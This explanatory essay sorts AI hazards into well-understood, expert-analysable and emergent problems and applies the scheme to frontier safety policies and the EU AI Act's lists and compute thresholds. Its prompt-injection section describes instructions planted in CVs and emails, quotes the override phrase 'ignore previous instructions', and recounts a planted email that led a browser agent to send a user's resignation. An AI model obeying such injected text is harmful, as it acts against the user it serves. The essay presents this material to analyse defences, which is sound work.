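# Deciding which kind of problem an AI risk is before choosing how to govern it

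## Three kinds of risk problem and how each is governed

Governments and AI companies can try to limit the harm that AI systems might do by writing rules, commissioning tests, or releasing a system gradually and watching what happens. The right approach to a hazard depends largely on how much anyone can find out about it beforehand. Researchers in management and risk studies did most of the thinking on this question before today's AI systems existed, and everyday hazards are enough to illustrate it.

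Everyone can see why a locked fire exit is dangerous, and the obvious remedy is to keep it unlocked and have someone check it. A homeowner who finds a crack in a wall can't tell old plaster from a failing foundation, but a structural engineer can take measurements and work it out before anything falls down. When a school opens an online forum for its pupils, bullying may or may not take hold, and no specialist can work out in advance what form it will take, because that depends on how the pupils respond to one another and to what the teachers do about it. The sensible course is to open the forum to a few classes, watch what happens, and be ready to change it or shut it.

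Each of these hazards belongs to a different regime, a kind of risk problem defined by how much people can know about cause and effect in advance. In a well-understood problem, the causes and remedies are common knowledge, so a fixed rule or checklist is enough. In an expert-analysable problem, cause and effect are stable but not obvious, and specialists can establish them beforehand with tests and models. An emergent problem arises from interactions among people, machines or both, and people can recognise it only by trying, watching and adjusting. The regime doesn't depend on how severe the harm would be. An unguarded factory press can kill, but the danger is well understood.

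### Where the division comes from

The division owes most to a scheme from management. In *The new dynamics of strategy* (*IBM Systems Journal*, 2003), Kurtz and Snowden accepted that many situations have an underlying order that enough study will reveal, but disputed that all do. In situations with such an order, they called a relation between cause and effect "known" if it repeats, people can predict it, and no reasonable person disputes it. They called it "knowable" if it is stable but only a few people understand it, or nobody has yet spent the time and money to trace it. Both terms refer to what an organisation or a society knows, so a firm's travel policy counts as known even when an employee hasn't read it.

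In a "complex" situation, many agents interact, and patterns form that people can recognise but could not have predicted. The path to the outcome looks logical in hindsight, but several other outcomes would have looked just as logical had they happened. Kurtz and Snowden call this retrospective coherence, and they warn that an organisation that turns last time's pattern into a procedure will meet a different pattern next time. In "chaos", their remaining domain, nobody can see any relation between cause and effect, and there is no time to look for one.

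The scheme reached a wide readership through Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, who presented it to executives as the Cynefin framework (a Welsh word, pronounced roughly "ku-nev-in"). They renamed known situations "simple" and knowable ones "complicated", and they kept a recommended sequence of steps for each domain:

- Simple: sense, categorise, respond. A clerk who receives too small a loan payment looks up the loan documents and follows their terms.
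- Complicated: sense, analyse, respond. A motorist with a knocking engine takes the car to a mechanic.
- Complex: probe, sense, respond. Managers run small experiments, see what comes of them, and build on the results they like.
- Chaotic: act, sense, respond. Someone restores a measure of order first and asks questions later.

Their best-known comparison is between a Ferrari and the Brazilian rainforest. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and reassemble it unchanged, but nobody can do that with a forest, where species, weather and watercourses keep altering one another.

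A team led by Ortwin Renn developed a framework for the International Risk Governance Council, which described it in detail in a 2005 white paper (IRGC, 2017). The white paper distinguishes simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risk problems. A simple problem has an obvious cause and an agreed remedy, and routine measures are enough. A complex problem has many interacting causes, but specialists can model how they lead to the harm. With an uncertain problem, the evidence is not good enough to build a reliable model, so Renn's team recommended precaution and resilience. With an ambiguous problem, people interpret the same evidence differently or disagree about what is worth protecting, so the team recommended public discussion.

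An older scheme, from Funtowicz and Ravetz's *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), also considers the size of the stakes. It places problems on two axes, uncertainty about the system and the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, applied science can handle the problem with standard routines. Where either is moderate, the problem needs "professional consultancy", the kind of judgement a surgeon or senior engineer uses when each case differs from the last. Where either is high, the problem calls for "post-normal science", which deals with issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Their main example is planning for a rise in sea level, and Funtowicz later added the COVID-19 pandemic in *A quick guide to post-normal science*. High stakes alone can therefore put a problem beyond professional consultancy, even when the science is fairly solid.

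In a 2010 *Nature* commentary, *Keep it complex*, Andy Stirling followed the economist Frank Knight in reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, and distinguished it from three other conditions. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Under ambiguity, experts disagree about how to frame the options, benefits or harms. Under ignorance, "we don't know what we don't know". Stirling complained that advisers treat all of these as risk because politicians want a single definite answer.

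| Regime | Kurtz and Snowden | Snowden and Boone | White paper of 2005 | Funtowicz and Ravetz | Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood | known | simple | simple | applied science | risk |
| Expert-analysable | knowable | complicated | complex | professional consultancy | risk, sometimes uncertainty |
| Emergent | complex | complex | uncertain | post-normal science | uncertainty, ignorance |
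| None: a crisis under way | chaos | chaotic | no category | no category | no category |
| None: values in dispute | no category | no category | ambiguous | post-normal science | ambiguity |

The columns correspond only roughly. Uncertainty in the white paper's sense can come from a lack of data, which more research might fix, but research beforehand cannot remove the uncertainty in an emergent problem.

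The table also shows that the Council and Cynefin use the word "complex" differently. The Council calls a risk complex if experts can work it out, which is close to what Cynefin calls "complicated". In Cynefin, "complex" means emergent. A regulator who reads in one report that a hazard is complex, and takes the remedy for complex problems from another, may give an expert panel a question that no panel can answer, or run cautious trials on something an engineer could have calculated. Writers on AI mostly use the word as Cynefin does. For instance, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adopts Herbert Simon's definition, in which the behaviour of a complex system is not easy to infer even from knowledge of its parts and the laws of their interaction.

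### What the division leaves out

Chaos is not one of the three regimes because it describes a moment that any kind of hazard can produce. When an intruder is inside a computer network, the people in charge do well to cut the connection before they work out how the intruder got in. Snowden and Boone give the attacks of September 11, 2001 as their example. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, issued orders from the top and they worked, but the same style drew wide criticism in his ordinary work as mayor. Acting first gives people time, but once the emergency is over they still have to decide what kind of problem it was.

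Disagreement about values can arise in any regime. Two people may accept every known fact about a hazard and still differ over whether the benefit is worth the danger. Stirling observes that experts who seem to disagree are often answering different questions, such as whether something is safe, whether it is tolerable, or whether it is worse than what exists already. More testing will not settle these differences. Funtowicz and Ravetz would let everyone with a stake in the issue help judge the evidence, which they argue improves the science as well as the politics. They note that local residents were the first to spot the pattern of symptoms behind Lyme disease.

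Cynefin is also difficult to use for classification, because Kurtz and Snowden designed it to help a group reach a shared view of a situation through discussion, and they distinguished it sharply from schemes that sort things into categories. They say its value comes less from logical argument or empirical verification than from its effect on the people who use it. So Cynefin is no evidence that hazards fall into natural kinds, and Kurtz and Snowden expected order and "un-order" to occur together in real life. The three regimes are still useful if a label is treated as a working judgement about one hazard at one time, which can change. Everything knowable can become known if somebody funds the work, and Funtowicz and Ravetz describe how lead in petrol went from an open dispute to a consensus that the danger to health was unacceptable, although the evidence was still inconclusive.

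### The method that fits each regime

A fixed rule with an audit suits a well-understood problem. The rule can be short because nobody has to work out the danger afresh each time, and two competent inspectors looking at the same fire exit should reach the same verdict. Managers can delegate or automate the work. The weakness is complacency: Snowden and Boone note that best practice is by definition past practice, and staff who have followed a procedure successfully for years find it hard to notice that conditions have changed. They suggest giving dissenters a channel, anonymous if necessary, for early warnings. Auditors should therefore check occasionally whether the rule still fits the hazard, as well as whether people are obeying it.

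An expert-analysable problem calls for expert assessment against a threshold. Somebody decides beforehand how much danger is acceptable, then specialists test and model the hazard to see whether it exceeds that limit. For example, an engineer might calculate whether a new machine would exceed a floor's permitted load per square metre. Measurement cannot determine how much danger to accept, so the choice of threshold belongs to whoever answers for the outcome. If managers choose the threshold after seeing the result, they can set it wherever it makes the result acceptable.

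This method depends heavily on trust, because the people who decide usually cannot check the analysis themselves. Kurtz and Snowden think experts' habits of thought are most dangerous here, since one small error in an assumption can lead to a false conclusion that is very hard to trace. Competent experts can also disagree, and Funtowicz and Ravetz consider it unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complicated plant. Stirling found more worrying disagreement in one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. He gathered 63 studies that estimated the cost of the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many of them gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but results across the 63 studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and a reader could use them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

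A single confident assessment is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even where expert analysis is the right approach. Stirling recommends publishing the disagreement among experts. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does something similar when it reports members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them, and this doesn't prevent it from setting an interest rate.

Emergent problems need small, reversible steps, monitoring, and someone with the power to halt them. Kurtz and Snowden illustrate this with a group of West Point graduates who had to manage playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives and drew up backup plans in advance, but when they tried to impose their design on the children, they produced chaos. Experienced teachers allow some freedom at the start, then step in to steady the patterns they want and break up the ones they don't. Snowden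 and Boone ask for experiments that are "safe to fail", which is the most important condition. A step meets it only if its worst plausible result is tolerable and someone can undo it. Monitoring has to be broad enough to catch problems nobody predicted, and it is of little use unless the people who see them have the authority to halt the release.

Kolt and colleagues argue that in tightly connected systems damage spreads from one part to the next, so by the time the evidence is good it may be too late to intervene. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, when officials know least. Snowden and Boone advise leaders to step back a little and let patterns emerge, but they were writing for business executives, for whom a failed experiment mostly costs money. The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as the experiment is contained. Where even the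 smallest available step could do irreversible harm, precaution has to replace probing, either by holding back or by putting safeguards in place before the evidence is in.

The power to stop also raises the question of what should trigger it. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all of them allow for revision but none specifies what information would prompt it. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail in complex systems. But it means that much depends on the judgement of whoever holds the power to stop, and on their willingness to use it.

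People disagree about how many AI hazards are emergent, but Kolt and colleagues make a good case that some are. The standard measure of error in training falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but the particular abilities a model gains are less predictable. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was built much like its predecessors but, unlike them, could learn a new task from a few examples. Models that behave badly in one area, such as by writing insecure code, also tend to behave badly in unrelated areas, such as by giving malicious advice. Algorithms that predict house prices can also change the prices they later predict.

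Paz (2025) goes further in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that risk-based AI regulation often fails because it assumes simple chains of cause and effect and predictable reactions from the companies and people it regulates. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the results of using an AI system in a particular setting may be too uncertain to calculate a risk at all. Both arguments concern the assumptions behind such laws and do not measure how any law has performed. They can also lead readers to conclude that everything is complex, an overreaction Kurtz and Snowden warned against. If a customer-service chatbot exposes card numbers because a programmer left a database open, the hazard involves AI but is well understood. The regime has to be judged for each hazard rather than for AI as a whole.

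### Frontier safety policies and capability thresholds

Much of the material for such judgements is in frontier safety policies, which are companies' published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) also counts at least twelve and reports that the number more than doubled during 2025. Nine of the twelve policies METR examined rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, identifies the ability the model would need to do so, and tests its models for that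 ability. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's weapons risk as "high" if, among other things, the model gives someone with a science degree meaningful help in making a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company strengthens its protection against theft of the model and restricts what users can get from it. Most of the policies also set conditions under which the company will hold back a release.

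This is expert assessment against a threshold, so a company that relies on it is treating the hazard as expert-analysable. Google DeepMind reveals this assumption when it says that it derives its thresholds from the main "foreseeable" paths to severe harm. All twelve policies also say that they will be revised as understanding improves, which is closer to the method for emergent problems.

The policies differ in how precisely they define their thresholds. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers thresholds in words, which it defends as more flexible while understanding of the field is still immature. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. These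 gaps make one another worse, because a threshold in words leaves more to the assessor's judgement, so it matters much more whether the assessor works for the company.

Companies and laws seldom use the three labels or any equivalent. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts AI by level of risk, not by kind of problem. In the cases that follow, the label is therefore an inference from the method someone chose. A fixed list suggests that whoever wrote it thought they understood the hazard, a set of tests suggests that they expected experts to resolve it, and a staged release with close monitoring suggests that they expected surprises. This inference can be wrong, because a legislature may choose a fixed rule that courts can enforce, or a company may release a product gradually because its servers can't handle the load, without either having asked what kind of problem it faced.

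## How to tell the kinds apart, and what a wrong answer costs

It is safer to judge the regime beforehand, by asking about the hazard itself, than to infer it from a method somebody has already chosen. Five questions do most of the work, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Has this harm happened often enough to count?
2. Do independent experts agree on how it comes about?
3. Do tests predict how the system behaves in use?
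4. Does the hazard change when people or other systems respond to it?
5. Can someone undo a mistake?

A long record of the harm and an agreed cause point to a well-understood problem. When the record is short but experts agree on the cause and their tests correctly predict what happens in use, the problem is expert-analysable. Failed tests are harder to interpret, because the hazard may be emergent or the tests may just be poor. The clearest sign of an emergent problem is a hazard that keeps changing as people respond to it. This sign outweighs a reassuring record, because the old counts and tests measured the hazard before it changed. Whether someone can undo a mistake affects how much harm a wrong classification will do and whether a staged release is safe to try, but it doesn't affect which regime the problem belongs to.

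### Applying the questions to prompt injection

Many AI products now use a language model as an agent that reads web pages or emails and then acts for its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in the material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Security staff often compare this with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database carries them out. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous.

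To measure how often a harm occurs, people need to know how many incidents there were and how many times one could have occurred. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, describes how an evaluation with plenty of data can still fail because nobody has defined those opportunities for harm. The figures on prompt injection have this weakness. Google searched an archive of the public web, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known attack phrases, and staff reviewed what the software flagged. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could miss unusual wording. Most importantly, Google counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many agents read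 those pages or obeyed the injected instructions. The count may also be out of date, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

Experts do largely agree on the mechanism. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser, also concludes that nobody is likely ever to solve prompt injection fully. OpenAI sells the product and has every reason to be more optimistic, so its agreement with a government agency is some evidence that the conclusion is right. But the agreed cause explains why prompt injection has no complete remedy, whereas understanding the cause of SQL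 injection led to one. Developers use "parameterised queries", which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor types, so the database cannot mistake one for the other.

Tests predict behaviour in use rather poorly. OpenAI trained a model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model proposes a prompt injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would react, and revises the attack several times. It found strategies that had not turned up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one, a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. These findings help OpenAI defend the agent, but they also show how much the earlier tests had missed. More testing does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left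 agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

Tests may improve. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take real conversations from an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and check the result. The method works least well when the model uses tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the state of outside systems that have since changed. Unfortunately, prompt injection can also do the most damage when a model uses tools.

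Prompt injection clearly changes in response to what people do about it. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" achieves little, David C points out, because attackers can reword it endlessly. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, and Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more valuable targets and criminals automate their work. But attackers also adapt to defences against SQL injection, and a parameterised query still blocks the injection whatever they type, so adaptation alone doesn't make a problem emergent. The test is whether a new response can reopen the hazard after somebody has closed it, as it can with prompt injection.

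Whether someone can undo an agent's mistake depends on what the agent has permission to do. A user can throw away a bad summary, but OpenAI's list of possible consequences also includes sending money and deleting files. Developers can design agents so that fewer mistakes are irreversible. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's material should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

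Taken together, the answers make prompt injection an emergent problem, and the proposed remedies fit that classification. David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, log what the model does, watch for failed attempts, and choose another technology if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. A firm that buys a filter and assumes the problem is solved has treated an emergent problem as a well-understood one. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protection, and it took a decade of breaches before defaults improved.

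### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent with a hazard it has not yet classified. The company can apply a fixed rule, commission an expert assessment, or release the agent in stages. The table gives a total for each choice, combining the expense of the method, any delay and any resulting harm. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

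| Method | Well-understood (probability 0.5) | Expert-analysable (0.4) | Emergent (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1 | 10 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Expert assessment | 4 | 4 | 40 | 7.6 |
| Staged release | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The expected cost is the sum of each cost multiplied by its probability. For the fixed rule this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5, of which 6 comes from the one-in-ten chance of an emergent problem. Expert assessment has the lowest expected cost, even though the problem is most likely well-understood, in which case a fixed rule would have the lowest cost.

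Staged release becomes the cheaper choice if the company thinks the probability of an emergent problem is above one in six. Let p be that probability. Expert assessment costs 40 if the problem is emergent and 4 in either of the other regimes, so its expected cost is 4(1 − p) + 40p, or 4 + 36p. That equals the 10 for staged release when p is one in six. The company doesn't need to know how the remaining probability divides between the other two regimes.

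If the company could learn the regime before choosing, its cost would be 1, 4 or 10, depending on the regime, and its expected cost would fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.1. Perfect classification is therefore worth 4.5, the difference between 7.6 and 3.1. No real investigation is perfect, so 4.5 is the most the company should spend on one. Most of that value comes from finding out whether the problem is emergent. If the company learned only this, it would use staged release for an emergent problem and expert assessment otherwise. Its expected cost would then be 4.6, a saving of 3.0. On these numbers, it makes sense to put most of the effort into finding out whether tests predict behaviour and whether the hazard changes in response.

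The example assumes that delay, money and injury can be measured on one scale, that the hazard belongs to exactly one regime, and that the company chooses once and never revises its choice. Staged release costs 10 in every regime only if the first stage is small enough for its failure to be tolerable. The result also depends on that figure. If staged release cost 20 instead, it would be the better choice only when the chance of an emergent problem exceeded four in nine.

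The probabilities are the most doubtful part, since Stirling's point about uncertainty was that people often have no sound basis for them. This is less of a problem here because the company only has to judge whether the chance is above or below the switching point of one in six. People may agree on that even if they can't defend an exact figure.

### Errors in both directions

Under-classification means treating a hazard as better understood than it is, and over-classification means the opposite. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) draws a related distinction about which AI systems a set of rules covers. A classification is underinclusive if it leaves out systems that pose the risks in question, and overinclusive if it includes systems that need no extra oversight. But a rule can cover exactly the right systems and still apply the wrong method to them.

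In the invented example, using a fixed rule for an emergent problem costs 50 more than the right method, while using staged release for a well-understood problem costs only 9 more. Under-classification can also go unnoticed, because auditors keep reporting full compliance with a rule that no longer controls the hazard. Paz sees something like this in AI regulation generally, where lawmakers assume they can list the harms in advance.

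Over-classification is less dramatic but still harmful. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends wider safety margins, longer testing and carefully staged deployment for the most capable systems, and accepts that these could slow development significantly. That delay may be justified for a hazard nobody understands. But if an engineer could have assessed the hazard in a week, the delay deprives users of the product's benefits without making them any safer. If the product is a medical tool, the delay may do more harm than the hazard would have done, which would reverse the asymmetry in the invented numbers.

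Rules written for uncertainty also tend to be vague. Kasirzadeh criticises Anthropic's 2023 safety policy for leaving its highest levels of danger undefined, which could let the standard keep changing and let people postpone safeguards. Over-classification can also fail to prevent the original harm. If a regulator had told website owners to monitor SQL injection and adapt as they learned, inspectors could not have told who was complying, and many sites would have stayed vulnerable to an attack that one specific coding rule prevents.

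Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar tension in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Classification doesn't remove the dilemma, but it does help policymakers decide whether to wait, since waiting is likely to help with an expert-analysable problem and much less with an emergent one.

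### Why AI has the marks of a complex system

How often the switching point matters depends on how common emergent problems are in AI. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) names five properties that AI shares with complex systems such as financial markets and insect colonies: nonlinear growth, abilities that appear unpredictably as models get larger, feedback loops, cascading failures, and susceptibility to catastrophe.

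The evidence for these is uneven. As an example of nonlinear growth, they cite the computing power used to train models, which rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, but such a steady trend is fairly easy to forecast. The resulting abilities are harder to forecast, as GPT-3 showed. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to stay too hard for AI for several years.

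Feedback loops arise because developers train new models on public data that includes text written by earlier models, so errors can compound. People hired to label training data sometimes hand the work to AI, and developers increasingly use some models to judge the safety of others. Cascades are possible because many firms build their products on the same few large models, so a minor defect in one model can appear in every product built on it. Kolt and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a cascade, in which an AI system controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on. They regard the degree of connection to other systems as a central factor in judging the risk, and expect AI in closed settings to pose less severe dangers.

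From this they derive three principles for regulators. Regulators should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, which may mean automated oversight where human reviewers can't keep up. They should revise their methods as they learn more while keeping their overall goals fixed, as environmental managers do. And they should be willing to act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim test results suggest a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results or a study of exactly how likely the harm is.

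Critics of this kind of precaution say it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that the costs of delay and of early action often grow differently. Delay multiplies damage that spreads through connected systems, while extra safeguards usually add a roughly fixed cost. In the invented example, if expert assessment of an emergent problem cost 400 instead of 40, staged release would be the better choice once the chance of an emergent problem passed one in 66.

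The reply is persuasive for hazards that spread this way, but Kolt and colleagues leave identifying those hazards to future work. Acting early can also be risky, because a mistaken rule may be hard to remove. The case for intervening early therefore depends on the regulator being able and willing to reverse the intervention later.

### Objections to classifying first

Real hazards rarely fit one regime. Kurtz and Snowden compare the mixture of order and un-order to historic towns, where planned streets run into streets that grew without a plan. Their workshops suggest a way to handle such hazards. Participants write items on notes and place them on a wall, and when a note falls on the boundary between domains, they split it and put a piece on each side. A company can split prompt injection the same way. A fixed rule can govern an agent's permissions, specialists can measure how often a particular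 defence fails against known attacks, and only monitoring will reveal the attacks nobody has thought of.

Splitting a hazard into parts can miss risks that arise when the parts combine. Kasirzadeh warns that several models might each fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk but exceed it together, and that attackers might combine models that are individually safe. Anyone who splits a hazard therefore has to ask the five questions again about the parts in combination, because the whole may well be "emergent" even if no part is.

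Hazards also move between regimes, so a correct label can become wrong. SQL injection became a well-understood problem only after years of breaches. It is more dangerous when a well-understood problem stops being one, because success with a fixed rule breeds complacency. Kurtz and Snowden think that the longer a stable period lasts, the more likely it is to end in a sudden collapse. They also describe one kind of boundary that people don't notice until they have crossed it.

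The best reply is to give every label a review date and write down what would change it. For prompt injection, a company might reconsider the label when an agent gains a new tool or when attackers get past a defence that had worked in tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) supports such checks after release, because a system's input data may shift, users may change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and people may find new uses for it. Sudden changes can happen between reviews, so somebody still has to watch for them.

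A harder objection is that the people who classify a hazard usually have an interest in the answer. Kurtz and Snowden noticed that the more an issue matters, the more people pull it towards the domain where they feel most powerful. People who like order want rules, and experts want more research. AI companies classify their own models, so they also have a financial interest in the answer. Kasirzadeh worries that a company might argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules, and wants developers held accountable above all for rating a dangerous model as safe. Kolt and colleagues note that demands for more evidence can help those who want to delay regulation.

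Suppose, in the invented example, that expert assessment misses an emergent problem and the company bears only a quarter of the cost of 40, because the rest falls on the public. The company's cost is then at most 10, and staged release would cost it 10 whether or not the problem was emergent. The company would therefore gain nothing by choosing staged release, however likely an emergent problem was.

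A company that declined to classify the risk would still have this bias, because it would still choose a method based on some view of the hazard. Written answers to the five questions at least give an outsider something to dispute. In their workshops, Kurtz and Snowden prefer to remove large differences in power before a group starts, because otherwise people watch what the boss does. They also have different levels of management classify the same items separately and then compare the results. An AI company could ask its safety staff and its product managers to do this, with an outside assessor as a third group. But outsiders can judge the answers only if the company shows them the evidence.

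Using Cynefin to sort hazards may be acceptable, even though its designers meant it as an aid to discussion. In a post for The Cynefin Co, his consultancy, Snowden calls sorting a legitimate and efficient use that is good enough for many people, but warns that it can lead to serious errors if the context shifts. He also defends firm boundaries, arguing that they make people decide which side they are on, whereas people given a smooth scale from chaotic to stable settle wherever they are most comfortable.

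The five questions don't depend on Cynefin. Someone who has never heard of it can still check whether tests predict behaviour. But the objection is right that something is lost when one person classifies hazards by filling in a form. If two groups put the same hazard in different regimes, Kurtz and Snowden would expect each group to learn something about its own view from the disagreement. A company that records only the agreed label loses that information.

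## Laws that sort AI by list and by number

Companies and courts need to know in advance what a law requires, so a legislature is less free than an engineer to treat a label as provisional. Most AI laws so far sort AI in ways that leave little room for dispute. Legislators list the uses they think dangerous, or they set a numerical threshold and regulate every model above it.

### The European list

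The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by intended purpose, the use a company offers them for. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* describes four tiers. The top tier lists banned practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. The "high risk" tier lists uses such as hiring, school admissions, border control and critical infrastructure. Systems in the "limited" tier carry only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Everything else is "minimal" risk and carries no duties.

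Before selling a high-risk system, a company must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how likely they are under the intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must then show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database. The Act mostly uses a list to decide whether a system is high-risk, as one would for a well-understood problem, but then requires expert assessment.

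A list works only if somebody can name the harm before it happens. That is a fair assumption for much of the high-risk tier, because the harm is older than the technology. Employers discriminated against job applicants long before they used software to do it, and lawyers know what the evidence looks like. But if nobody anticipated a use, it goes unlisted and the system falls into the lowest tier by default. The Act therefore treats an unknown hazard the same way as one known to be trivial.

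Even for listed uses, naming the harm is easier than measuring it. The *Overview* gives European meat inspection as an older example of sorting by risk. Meat inspectors can look for particular bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, whose effect on consumers is well established, but nobody has an equivalent test for a hiring program.

The Commission, the EU's executive, reviews the list every year and can add high-risk uses itself, but a new ban needs legislation. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. That harm was foreseeable when the Act passed in 2024, so a gap in a list may reflect what legislators chose to deal with as much as what they could have known.

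The new ban came in a package meant mainly to delay the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The agreement of May 2026 moved the date to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. Legislators had listed the uses years earlier, but specialists still hadn't worked out how a company would show that a system was acceptable. The package left in place the original bans, which have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

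### A number for models with no particular purpose

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A language model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit on a list of purposes. The member states began drafting provisions for general-purpose AI late in 2021. The release of ChatGPT a year later made the gap hard to ignore, and the Parliament proposed its own duties in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, and negotiators did not reach a compromise until December.

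British legislators have since met the same difficulty. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that frontier AI has many possible uses, whereas an ordinary tool does one job, and that its full potential is still unclear. The first gap the committee identifies in British regulation is that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable risks.

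Under the European compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have many more. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve and doesn't depend on any particular ability.

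Officials would struggle to apply that definition to each new model, so Article 51 supplies a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the hazard itself. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers can estimate the total with a simple approximation:

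training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. You can't tell from either figure whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

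The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than Europe's. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs will grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

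How each law treats a model below the threshold matters more. In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as test results or the number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover a model trained with less computation, however capable it is. From 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European rule is better at catching models that the threshold misclassifies, while the Californian one makes it easier for a small developer to know that the law doesn't apply.

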